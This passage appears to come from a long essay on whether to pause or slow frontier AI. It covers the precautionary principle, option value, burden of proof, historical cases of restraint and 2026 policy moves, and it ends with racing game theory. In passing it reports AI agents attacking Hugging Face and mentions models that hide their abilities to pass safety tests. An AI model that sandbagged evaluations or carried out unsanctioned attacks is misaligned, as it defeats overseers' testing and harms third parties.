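Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, to stop everyone from training frontier models, governments might build a system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism. If they exempted their armed forces, AI development might shift to the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater danger that someone would use AI to seize power. These dangers grow with the force governments use to impose a halt, whether or not they can enforce it.

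Continuing to develop AI may also concentrate power, which the experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues considered one of the more likely causes of catastrophe. Anyone who fears tyranny therefore has to compare the danger of a government that polices computers with that of a company or government that owns a superintelligence.

The risk of a pause also depends on its form. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work. Such a pause requires no new police powers and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He worries more about an international ban, which might become permanent because there would be nowhere left to continue the work. Chips and methods might also keep improving during a long ban, so AI would advance dangerously fast when the ban ended. Most of the critics of 2026 asked for pacing, which raises these worries less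 than a worldwide halt would.

### The precautionary principle

People who argue for caution often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is hard to dispute, but a government can't use it to determine whether a halt to AI would be cost-effective.

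Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, an activity that may cause serious harm shouldn't go ahead until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this would forbid every option. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market may prevent side effects, but patients may die of the disease the drug would have treated. Similarly, training a frontier model may end in catastrophe, but a halt may lead to millions of deaths or help a dictator, and nobody has shown that a halt is safe. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

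One reply is to restrict the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harms, and Sunstein himself has defended versions of this. The principle would then cover an AI that might kill everyone but not a drug that might cause headaches. An article in Lawfare argues that where a new technology carries a nontrivial but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. By this rule, regulation that delays some benefits of AI is better than unregulated development that could end in extinction.

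The restriction helps, but it doesn't settle the case for a halt. The deaths of 60 million people are irreversible and would count as a catastrophe in any other context, and so would a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Anyone who favors a halt still has to judge that extinction is so much worse, or so likely, that it outweighs these dangers.

Sunstein warns in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that removing the worst case can be a mistake if it costs a great deal, eliminates possible "miracles" or creates uncertain new risks. Halting AI could do all three. A cure for ageing would be one such miracle, and a halt might delay it for a long time. But his warning applies much less to modest measures. Placing outside evaluators in each company, for example, would probably cost little and needn't delay any cure by much.

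### Keeping the choice open

Extinction, unlike delay, can't be reversed. A family unsure whether to cut down an old oak can leave it standing for a year and then decide, but if they cut it down now, they can't put it back. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Even people who don't mind taking risks have a reason to wait if they expect to learn something useful.

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if its developer releases it. The expected loss is 820 million lives. If a year of study had a 50 percent chance of revealing the danger, and the developer would then withhold the model, the expected loss would fall to 410 million. That saving is almost seven times the 60 million deaths that could result from a year's delay. But if the study could never reveal the danger, or the developer would release the model anyway, the delay would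 not reduce the expected loss.

This favours deciding on evidence rather than setting a fixed date. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a trial before public release, and then use the trial results to release or withdraw it. Bostrom finds that safety tests improve the expected outcome, because a developer can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Both proposals depend on tests that can detect the danger, and a model that hides its abilities may pass them.

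A delay isn't fully reversible either. People who die during it can't benefit from AI that arrives later, and a temporary ban may become permanent. Bostrom compares the second problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because people may prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrives.

Proposals for a pause also differ on when it should start. Bostrom wants to pause late, because researchers learn most from the system they are about to deploy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping much earlier, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous capabilities, and warns that even a five-year pause might not be enough. Bostrom's plan gives researchers better information but relies on them to recognise the last safe moment. The proposed agreement would leave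 a wider margin for error, but researchers would spend longer studying weaker models.

### Who has to prove what?

The evidence on whether frontier AI is dangerous is so poor that the dispute might be decided by who has the burden of proof, as in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove guilt and the defendant goes free if the jury can't tell. Developers may carry on if critics have to prove that frontier AI is dangerous, but they have to stop if they must prove that it is safe.

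There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on developers. They choose to create the risk and stand to profit from it, while most of the people exposed have never agreed to it. They also know far more about their models than anyone else, so critics might be unable to prove anything without their help. Drug companies have to test their products before selling them, and few people think patients should have to prove that a drug is harmful. In *Superintelligence*, a debate on The Cognitive Revolution, Max Tegmark took this side and defended a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement and public support.

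His opponent, the policy writer Dean Ball, put more weight on experimentation, competition and the practical difficulties of regulation. In a free society, people don't normally have to prove that their work is harmless before they start. Requiring proof of zero risk would amount to a ban. Restrictions also harm people, and those people are easy to overlook. Patients harmed by a bad drug can complain about the regulator who approved it, but people who die because a good drug was delayed rarely know whom to blame.

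Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, observes that interest groups on each side promote the principle that suits them. It might be fairer to require more evidence from whoever proposes the step that would be hardest to undo. Courts similarly demand stronger evidence to imprison people than to make them pay damages. A developer that wants to train a model capable of causing extinction should have to show that the risk is below a stated limit, though not that it is zero. Someone who wants a worldwide halt should have to show that it would prevent more harm than it caused, and explain how it could end. A short pause needs less evidence because a mistake would do less harm. But even a critic who asks for only a year should be able to say what researchers would do with it, and why that might lower the risk by 0.7 percentage points.

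## Is it too late to halt or slow AI?

Even if a critic could show that a pause would do more good than harm, some people might reply that it is too late for one. People who say this can mean at least four different things, most of which have little bearing on models that nobody has trained yet.

### Four meanings of "too late"

The spread of knowledge about how to build AI makes a halt harder to enforce and easier to reverse, but not impossible. Some people say it is too late because nobody can unlearn how to build AI. That premise is close to true, because researchers have published the main methods and thousands of engineers know them. But training a frontier model also takes thousands of specialised chips, and a government can keep those from people who know how to use them. Plenty of people likewise know how to enrich uranium, but few countries have managed it.

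Others mean that nobody can recall models already released. This is true of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download and copy. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that OpenAI delayed such a model twice in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back after release. But a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026).

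"Too late" can also be a prediction that no government will act. After Washington and Beijing both rebuffed Amodei's call for a slowdown, the blogger Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, "So I guess it ain't happening." Of the four claims, this one bears most directly on future training runs, since a halt that no government will enforce probably won't last. But it is a forecast of what people will choose, and they could choose differently. It may even come true because people believe it, including ministers who could prove it wrong by acting.

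Finally, some people who say it is too late mean that AI has already done harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some translators have lost work they won't get back. These harms raise questions about blame and compensation, but they don't justify further harm or make it too late to stop.

All four claims are partly true, and it is easy to move from "we can no longer avoid some of the risk" to "we can no longer avoid any of it". Suppose that the models already released carry a 2 percent chance of catastrophe whatever anyone does, and that the models developers plan to train would carry a further, independent 8 percent. The total risk is

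1 − 0.98 × 0.92 ≈ 0.098

or about 10 percent, and a halt would cut it to 2 percent. If the released models carried a 30 percent risk instead, the total would be about 36 percent, and a halt would cut it to 30. The halt achieves less in the second case, but it still removes almost 6 percentage points.

This assumes that stopping would leave the risk from existing models unchanged. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks the risk would rise. He blames Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks and argues that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. If he is right, a halt might do more harm than good. But his argument is that AI development makes people safer, and it would be just as strong if AI were easy to stop.

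### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with many inventions. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have kept cars out, but it had no obvious reason to. By 1960 its residents knew about smog and road deaths, but many lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

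Benson thought in 2023 that pausing AI development was already impossible, while Amodei thinks a pause that year would have been premature. He compares studying the dangers of AI using the models of the time to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency, so there can still be a period when people know enough to act and acting is still practical. Amodei evidently thinks that AI has entered such a period. Its length depends on how fast people learn about the dangers and how fast they come to rely on the technology. With AI, the period may start later because models keep showing new abilities after release, and end sooner because businesses adopt them within months.

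Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to assume that some of their decisions will turn out to be wrong, to look hard for the errors, and to prefer technologies that are quick and cheap to correct. This is good advice for any mistake that people survive. A hospital could follow it by keeping enough staff to run a ward without its AI system, and a developer could keep a new model on its own computers for a year before deciding whether to release the weights.

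### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes argued in his essay *Technological Momentum* (1994) that society shapes a technology while it is small, and that the technology increasingly shapes society as it grows. It gathers momentum and becomes hard to change because of the machines people have built for it, the skills they have learned and the organisations that depend on it.

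Hughes's best example comes from Germany. During the First World War, the chemical company BASF built huge high-pressure plants to make ammonia for explosives. When the war ended, its engineers and equipment were underused, so it applied the same techniques to making methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol was far too expensive to compete with imported oil, but by 1933 BASF's successor, IG Farben, had invested so much in the process that it made a deal with the new Nazi government, which guaranteed a price for the fuel.

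AI has plenty of this kind of momentum, in data centres, chip factories, engineers' careers and savers' pension funds. Each new data centre adds to the value a president may want to protect. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump said in November 2026 that he was open to "reasonable" rules for AI, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

A system with momentum can still change direction if several forces push on it at once. American carmakers resisted building small, efficient cars until the 1970s. Then an oil embargo raised the price of petrol, drivers bought Japanese cars, and Congress passed laws on pollution and fuel economy. Detroit's engineers soon found ways to make the changes their companies had opposed.

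A government that wanted to slow AI without relying on a ban could make developers pay for the damage their agents do, require them to carry insurance, and buy only from companies that admit outside inspectors. Some of this may not need new laws. Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has argued that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

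### Past attempts at restraint

In quite a few cases, people could have developed a technology, had some reason to, and held back. We would expect few such cases if technology were unstoppable.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments and still banned a few. The US government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them, because the feared accidents hadn't happened. By 1982 people with diabetes could buy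 insulin made by modified bacteria. The scientists paused for seven months and then carried on more carefully, which is close to what Amodei now proposes for AI.

Human reproductive cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies, and the Council of Europe added a binding protocol in 1998. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by much the same method, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had, but gave no evidence. The laws have gaps, and the United States has no federal ban. Low demand, public disgust and the danger to the child are probably much of the reason it hasn't happened.

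Ozone-destroying chemicals are a harder test, because a large industry already depended on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers. Although the agreement came too late to prevent the hole, it prevented far worse damage. Some of the gases last a century in the air, so scientists don't expect the hole to close until about 2066.

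The nuclear arms race shows how restraint can fail. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear materials. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons.

The failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was only partial. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden abandoned its programme, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs.

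In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed many technologies that people abandoned or chose not to build, and argued that such restraint is more common than most people assume. We notice the technologies around us and easily overlook the ones that were never built. His survey gives us good reason to doubt that every feasible technology gets built. But people dropped some of these technologies because they were useless or too expensive, and we can learn little from those cases about whether anyone would give up something as lucrative as AI.

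AI is harder to restrain than the technologies in the successful cases. There was never much money in cloned babies, and the makers of chlorofluorocarbons could sell substitutes. A developer that stopped training could go on selling its present models, but it would have no substitute for the stronger ones it expects to build. The scientists at Asilomar relied mostly on public grants, which their governments could withdraw, whereas private investors fund frontier AI. Compliance is also harder to verify than with nuclear tests, which shake the ground, because a training run looks from the outside much like any other work in a data centre.

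In other respects, AI may be easier to restrain. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, and nearly all of them depend on chips from a few suppliers. Many of the people in charge also say they want to slow down, which was hardly true of the chemical industry in 1974.

### Slowing down in 2026

OpenAI's pause over the summer showed that a leading company can stop some of its work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused only one stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company had found early evidence that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that it classes as critical. It used the time to tighten its test environments and extend its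 monitoring, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing progress on one of its models because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was still insisting its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

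A month later, Amodei published his plan. He had two reasons for changing course, the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
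2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and its allies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with evaluators. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well. In November, he also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

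Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. If the three bakeries in a town agreed to bake less bread, they could charge more for each loaf, so the law generally forbids such agreements. An agreement among AI companies to slow down can look similar. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly do good. According to an article in Lawfare, the problem is greatest for a coordinated pause, which may also be among the most valuable forms of cooperation.

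Amodei asked for a narrow exemption, while Altman said companies could start without one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit may fail, but it gives each company's lawyers a reason to advise silence. Congress could remove this obstacle by changing the law.

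### The response of governments

The third step met resistance from both sides. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The reaction is understandable, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on slowing down but also wants the United States to stay ahead by keeping advanced chips from China. In 1946, the Soviet Union objected to a plan that would have similarly left the Americans ahead.

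Trump wrote on 24 September, the day he met President Xi Jinping in Washington, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). Two days later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports that the two governments agreed to alert each other to AI incidents and hold further talks.

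IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models during training, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories do accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

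Both governments moved a little further in November. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi again on 19 November, Trump said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. But Washington had also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The prediction that no government will act has therefore been wrong about incident alerts and military decisions, though so far right about slowing AI development.

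Other governments have tried to fill the gap but have little power to do so. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the first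 framework agreement on ozone, which itself followed years of negotiation.

### A treaty based on chips

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that shows what an enforceable halt might look like. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the advance towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

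The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations as the limit allows.

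To enforce these limits, governments would find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in

10²² / (16 × 10¹⁵) = 625,000 seconds

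or about a week. They would need about two years to reach the upper limit. A small company could therefore break the rules on monitoring without much trouble, but it would have to be very patient to train a banned model.

Better methods are a bigger problem for the treaty than hidden chips. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, then after three years a legal training run could match one 27 times as large today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. Such research is much harder to monitor than chips, so officials would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations.

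The four researchers concede that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, and that it would end America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think it would have worked technically if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but that delay makes it harder because chips may spread and AI may speed up its own development. They estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

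Export controls complicate this plan. Bessent says China is ordering few American chips because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to track a second supply chain, and China will have to let them. Governments could prepare for this without agreeing to a halt. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its new talks with China to prepare ways to verify limits on AI.

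### Too much protection or too little?

Some critics think pacing would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Gomez, who had called the plan a cartel, objects to a few dominant American companies setting safety standards for the whole world. If audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. But a speed limit that applied only to the strongest models would give everyone else time to catch up, so whether pacing helps or hurts the leaders depends on whom the rules cover.

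Karpf objects that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill won't restrain it. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that they are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He adds that an evaluator paid a fifth as much as the people at the next desk would eventually apply to join them. Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

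This is a serious problem for the White House accord, which has no penalties. It is less serious for Amodei's full plan, since he wants governments to make outside evaluators compulsory. Evaluators can also be useful before that happens. METR and Redwood published embarrassing findings about OpenAI's agents, although they saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

Other critics think pacing is far too little. Mowshowitz calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "still woefully inadequate", and argues that a company racing to build superintelligence encourages its rivals to race too. The four people who wrote the draft treaty consider a halt the only acceptable course until researchers know how to control superintelligence. Even some people inside the industry doubt that AI companies can continue at full speed for much longer. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's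 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to do so responsibly.

Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei's plan might give researchers enough time if they need two years, but if they need twenty, it would only postpone the danger, unless each step made the next one easier. Evaluators who can verify a slowdown could help to verify a halt, and the draft treaty includes a version that governments could introduce in stages. But people who want a halt have reason to worry that voters will see inspectors at work, assume the problem is solved, and stop asking for more.

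## Does it excuse a developer that someone else would build it?

Even a developer who thinks AI is too dangerous may see no point in stopping alone, because somebody else would build the same models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and began to warn about AI. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Silk (2023) reports in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*

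When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). According to The Free Press Journal's summary of his account, they believe that if Anthropic doesn't get there first, someone less careful will. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, also said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

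Hinton's excuse is that his work made no difference, while the belief Coxon describes is that Anthropic's work makes things better. A company can't easily make both arguments. If it is more careful than the competitor that would take its place, then its work does make a difference, and it has to show that the difference is good.

### Making no difference

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist wishes his country didn't do such research, but points out that someone else would take the job if he refused. Glover notes that a contract killer could make the same argument.

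Some people who say "it makes no difference" mean that the difference is tiny. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits return, but now they have moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", but the villagers are just as hungry as before (quoted in Futility Closet, *Bean Counting*, 2013).

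Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person has done a share of it. In his example, each bandit took 100 beans, the equivalent of one lunch. Similarly, if 1,000 equally important engineers build a model that puts a million people out of work, each has done as much harm as someone who puts 1,000 people out of work, even though no translator who lost her job could trace the loss to any one engineer.

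This doesn't answer the weapons scientist, whose refusal would leave the total harm unchanged. People often reply, "What if everyone did that?" But Glover thinks a fair version of the question has to include the fact that an equally able scientist would take the job, and the answer is then the same as when we ask about one person's choice.

He puts more weight on side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, while his replacement might not have cared whether his own work was useful. Refusing on principle may make weapons research a little less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also set off more of the same, as when people who sell a falling currency frighten others into selling.

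Glover admits that these effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers may do little good by refusing, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could influence many people. Hinton's reputation put him much closer to Russell's position, so his refusal could have had influence even if Google could have found someone else to do his work.

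### Acts that harm only together

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives a case in which side effects don't matter. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman could have saved him by not firing. Anyone who looks only at the effects of each act must conclude that neither gunman did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit instead judged the two shots as a set. Together they killed the man, so each gunman acted wrongly by taking part. To keep bystanders out of the set, Parfit counted only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

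If two developers each train a model that would cause the same disaster, they are in much the same position as the gunmen. Neither could have saved anyone by holding back alone, but together they could have prevented the disaster.

Parfit later gave up this solution. In a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He now thought that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, and that each should do whatever has the best expected results, given what he or she has reason to believe. *Overdetermination and Obligation* defends another explanation, that the gunmen's intentions make their acts wrong. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* rejects the idea that people can harm someone together when they make nobody worse off, but concludes that this changes less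 about wrongness and responsibility than we might expect.

An AI developer has better intentions than a gunman, so an explanation based on intentions may not show that the developer acts wrongly. But Parfit's later view still does little to excuse it, because a developer rarely knows for certain that someone else would do the same thing. Suppose a company is about to train a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. If it refuses, there is a 90 percent chance that a competitor will train an equally dangerous model instead. The risk is then 0.9 in 1,000 if the company refuses and 1 in 1,000 if it goes ahead. Going ahead therefore adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what it would add if no competitor would step in. Among 8.2 billion people, that is still 820,000 expected deaths.

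A company that builds AI may also add to the risk from its competitors rather than replace it. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so the scientist who takes it keeps somebody else out. This is roughly true of an engineer who takes a job at Google. But when a company trains a frontier model, its competitors usually train theirs as well. If a competitor's model carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 whatever the company does, and the company builds a model with the same risk, the total rises to about 2 in 1,000. The company then adds the whole risk from its own model, even though someone else would have built one anyway.

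### Racing or holding back

The belief "better us than someone less careful" depends on what competitors do. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, can each race or hold back. If they make the same choice, each earns $1 trillion. If only one races, it earns $1.5 trillion and the other earns $500 billion. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if both hold back, 10 percent if one races and 12 percent if both do, because the first developer to race adds most of the risk. If a catastrophe happens, neither earns anything.

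The table shows Alder's prospects in billions of dollars. For example, if it races alone and cares only about money, it can expect 0.9 × 1,500 = 1,350. If it also counts a catastrophe as a loss of $10 trillion, it subtracts 0.1 × 10,000, which leaves 350.

| Alder | Birch | Chance of catastrophe | If Alder cares only about money | If Alder also counts a catastrophe as a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
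| Holds back | Holds back | 2% | 980 | 780 |
| Races | Holds back | 10% | 1,350 | 350 |
| Holds back | Races | 10% | 450 | −550 |
| Races | Races | 12% | 880 | −320 |

If Alder cares only about money, it should race whatever Birch does. If Birch holds back, Alder can expect $1,350 billion by racing and $980 billion by holding back. If Birch races, Alder can expect $880 billion by racing and $450 billion by holding back. If Birch reasons the same way, both race and each can expect $880 billion, although each could have expected $980 billion by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise from Birch to hold back wouldn't change Alder's decision, but a fine of more than $430 billion for racing would.

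If Alder also counts the $10 trillion loss, it should race only if Birch does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each developer wants to hold back if it can trust the other to do the same. With these numbers, Alder should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 35 percent chance that Birch will. Trust is harder with more competitors. If Alder had four, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back would be only 41 percent.

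However, $10 trillion is a very low value to put on a catastrophe that kills everyone, since it comes to about $1,200 per person. If Alder valued the loss at more than $21.5 trillion, or about $2,600 per person, it should hold back even if Birch raced, because joining would add 2 percentage points to the risk. So a developer that took the deaths at all seriously would stay out of this race unless it believed that taking part made the world safer.

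Suppose Alder says "better us than someone less careful" and is right, because its entry cuts the risk from Birch's racing from 10 percent to 8. Alder should then race if Birch does, however bad a catastrophe would be. But if Birch holds back, Alder has no careless competitor to improve on. Racing would probably raise the risk above 2 percent, and Alder could justify that only by its profits. A developer that sincerely believes "better us" should therefore want both to hold back.

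### The duty to offer assurance

A developer in this position owes its competitors, and everyone else at risk, a serious effort to make mutual restraint possible. Their racing isn't enough to justify joining them. Parfit argued in 1984 that someone who did the best he could, given what others did, may still have failed to do what he ought. If he belonged to a group that could have done better, and he could have persuaded the others to do so, he should have persuaded them. This duty seems to hold despite Parfit's change of mind, because persuading people is one person's act and has good effects of its own.

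One solution Parfit discusses is a conditional agreement, in which each person promises to do his part if everyone else makes the same promise, so nobody has to fear being the only one bound. He thought such agreements would rarely work in large groups because getting everyone to join is so hard, but only a handful of companies train frontier models.

A conditional promise would also suit companies that are afraid to stop alone. Stanciuc describes the industry as trapped, because everyone involved seems to believe that stopping would leave frontier development to whoever worries least. That fear might justify Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its one-sided promise to pause, but it can't justify refusing to stop if the others would stop too.

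OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter. It said that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But it left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a competitor could hardly rely on the offer.

Competitors need to be able to check that a promise is kept. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and Altman's promise to admit them too was a good start. OpenAI's conduct over the summer shows why they are needed. Nolan reports that, after its two-week pause, OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This may not have broken any promise, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want to know about it before the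 press briefing.

Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would give competitors little assurance, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

### Does a careful company slow the race?

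The leaders of AI companies can't plead ignorance, since they have warned about the dangers themselves. Häggström suggests four other reasons why they continue. They may think that someone else would build the technology anyway, which he illustrates with Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". They may also think that humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first, or have a macho confidence that they can solve the safety problems in time. Finally, they face strong commercial pressure. Häggström thinks all four play a part but stresses that explaining someone's behaviour doesn't excuse it. He compares developers who chase profits because others would anyway to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

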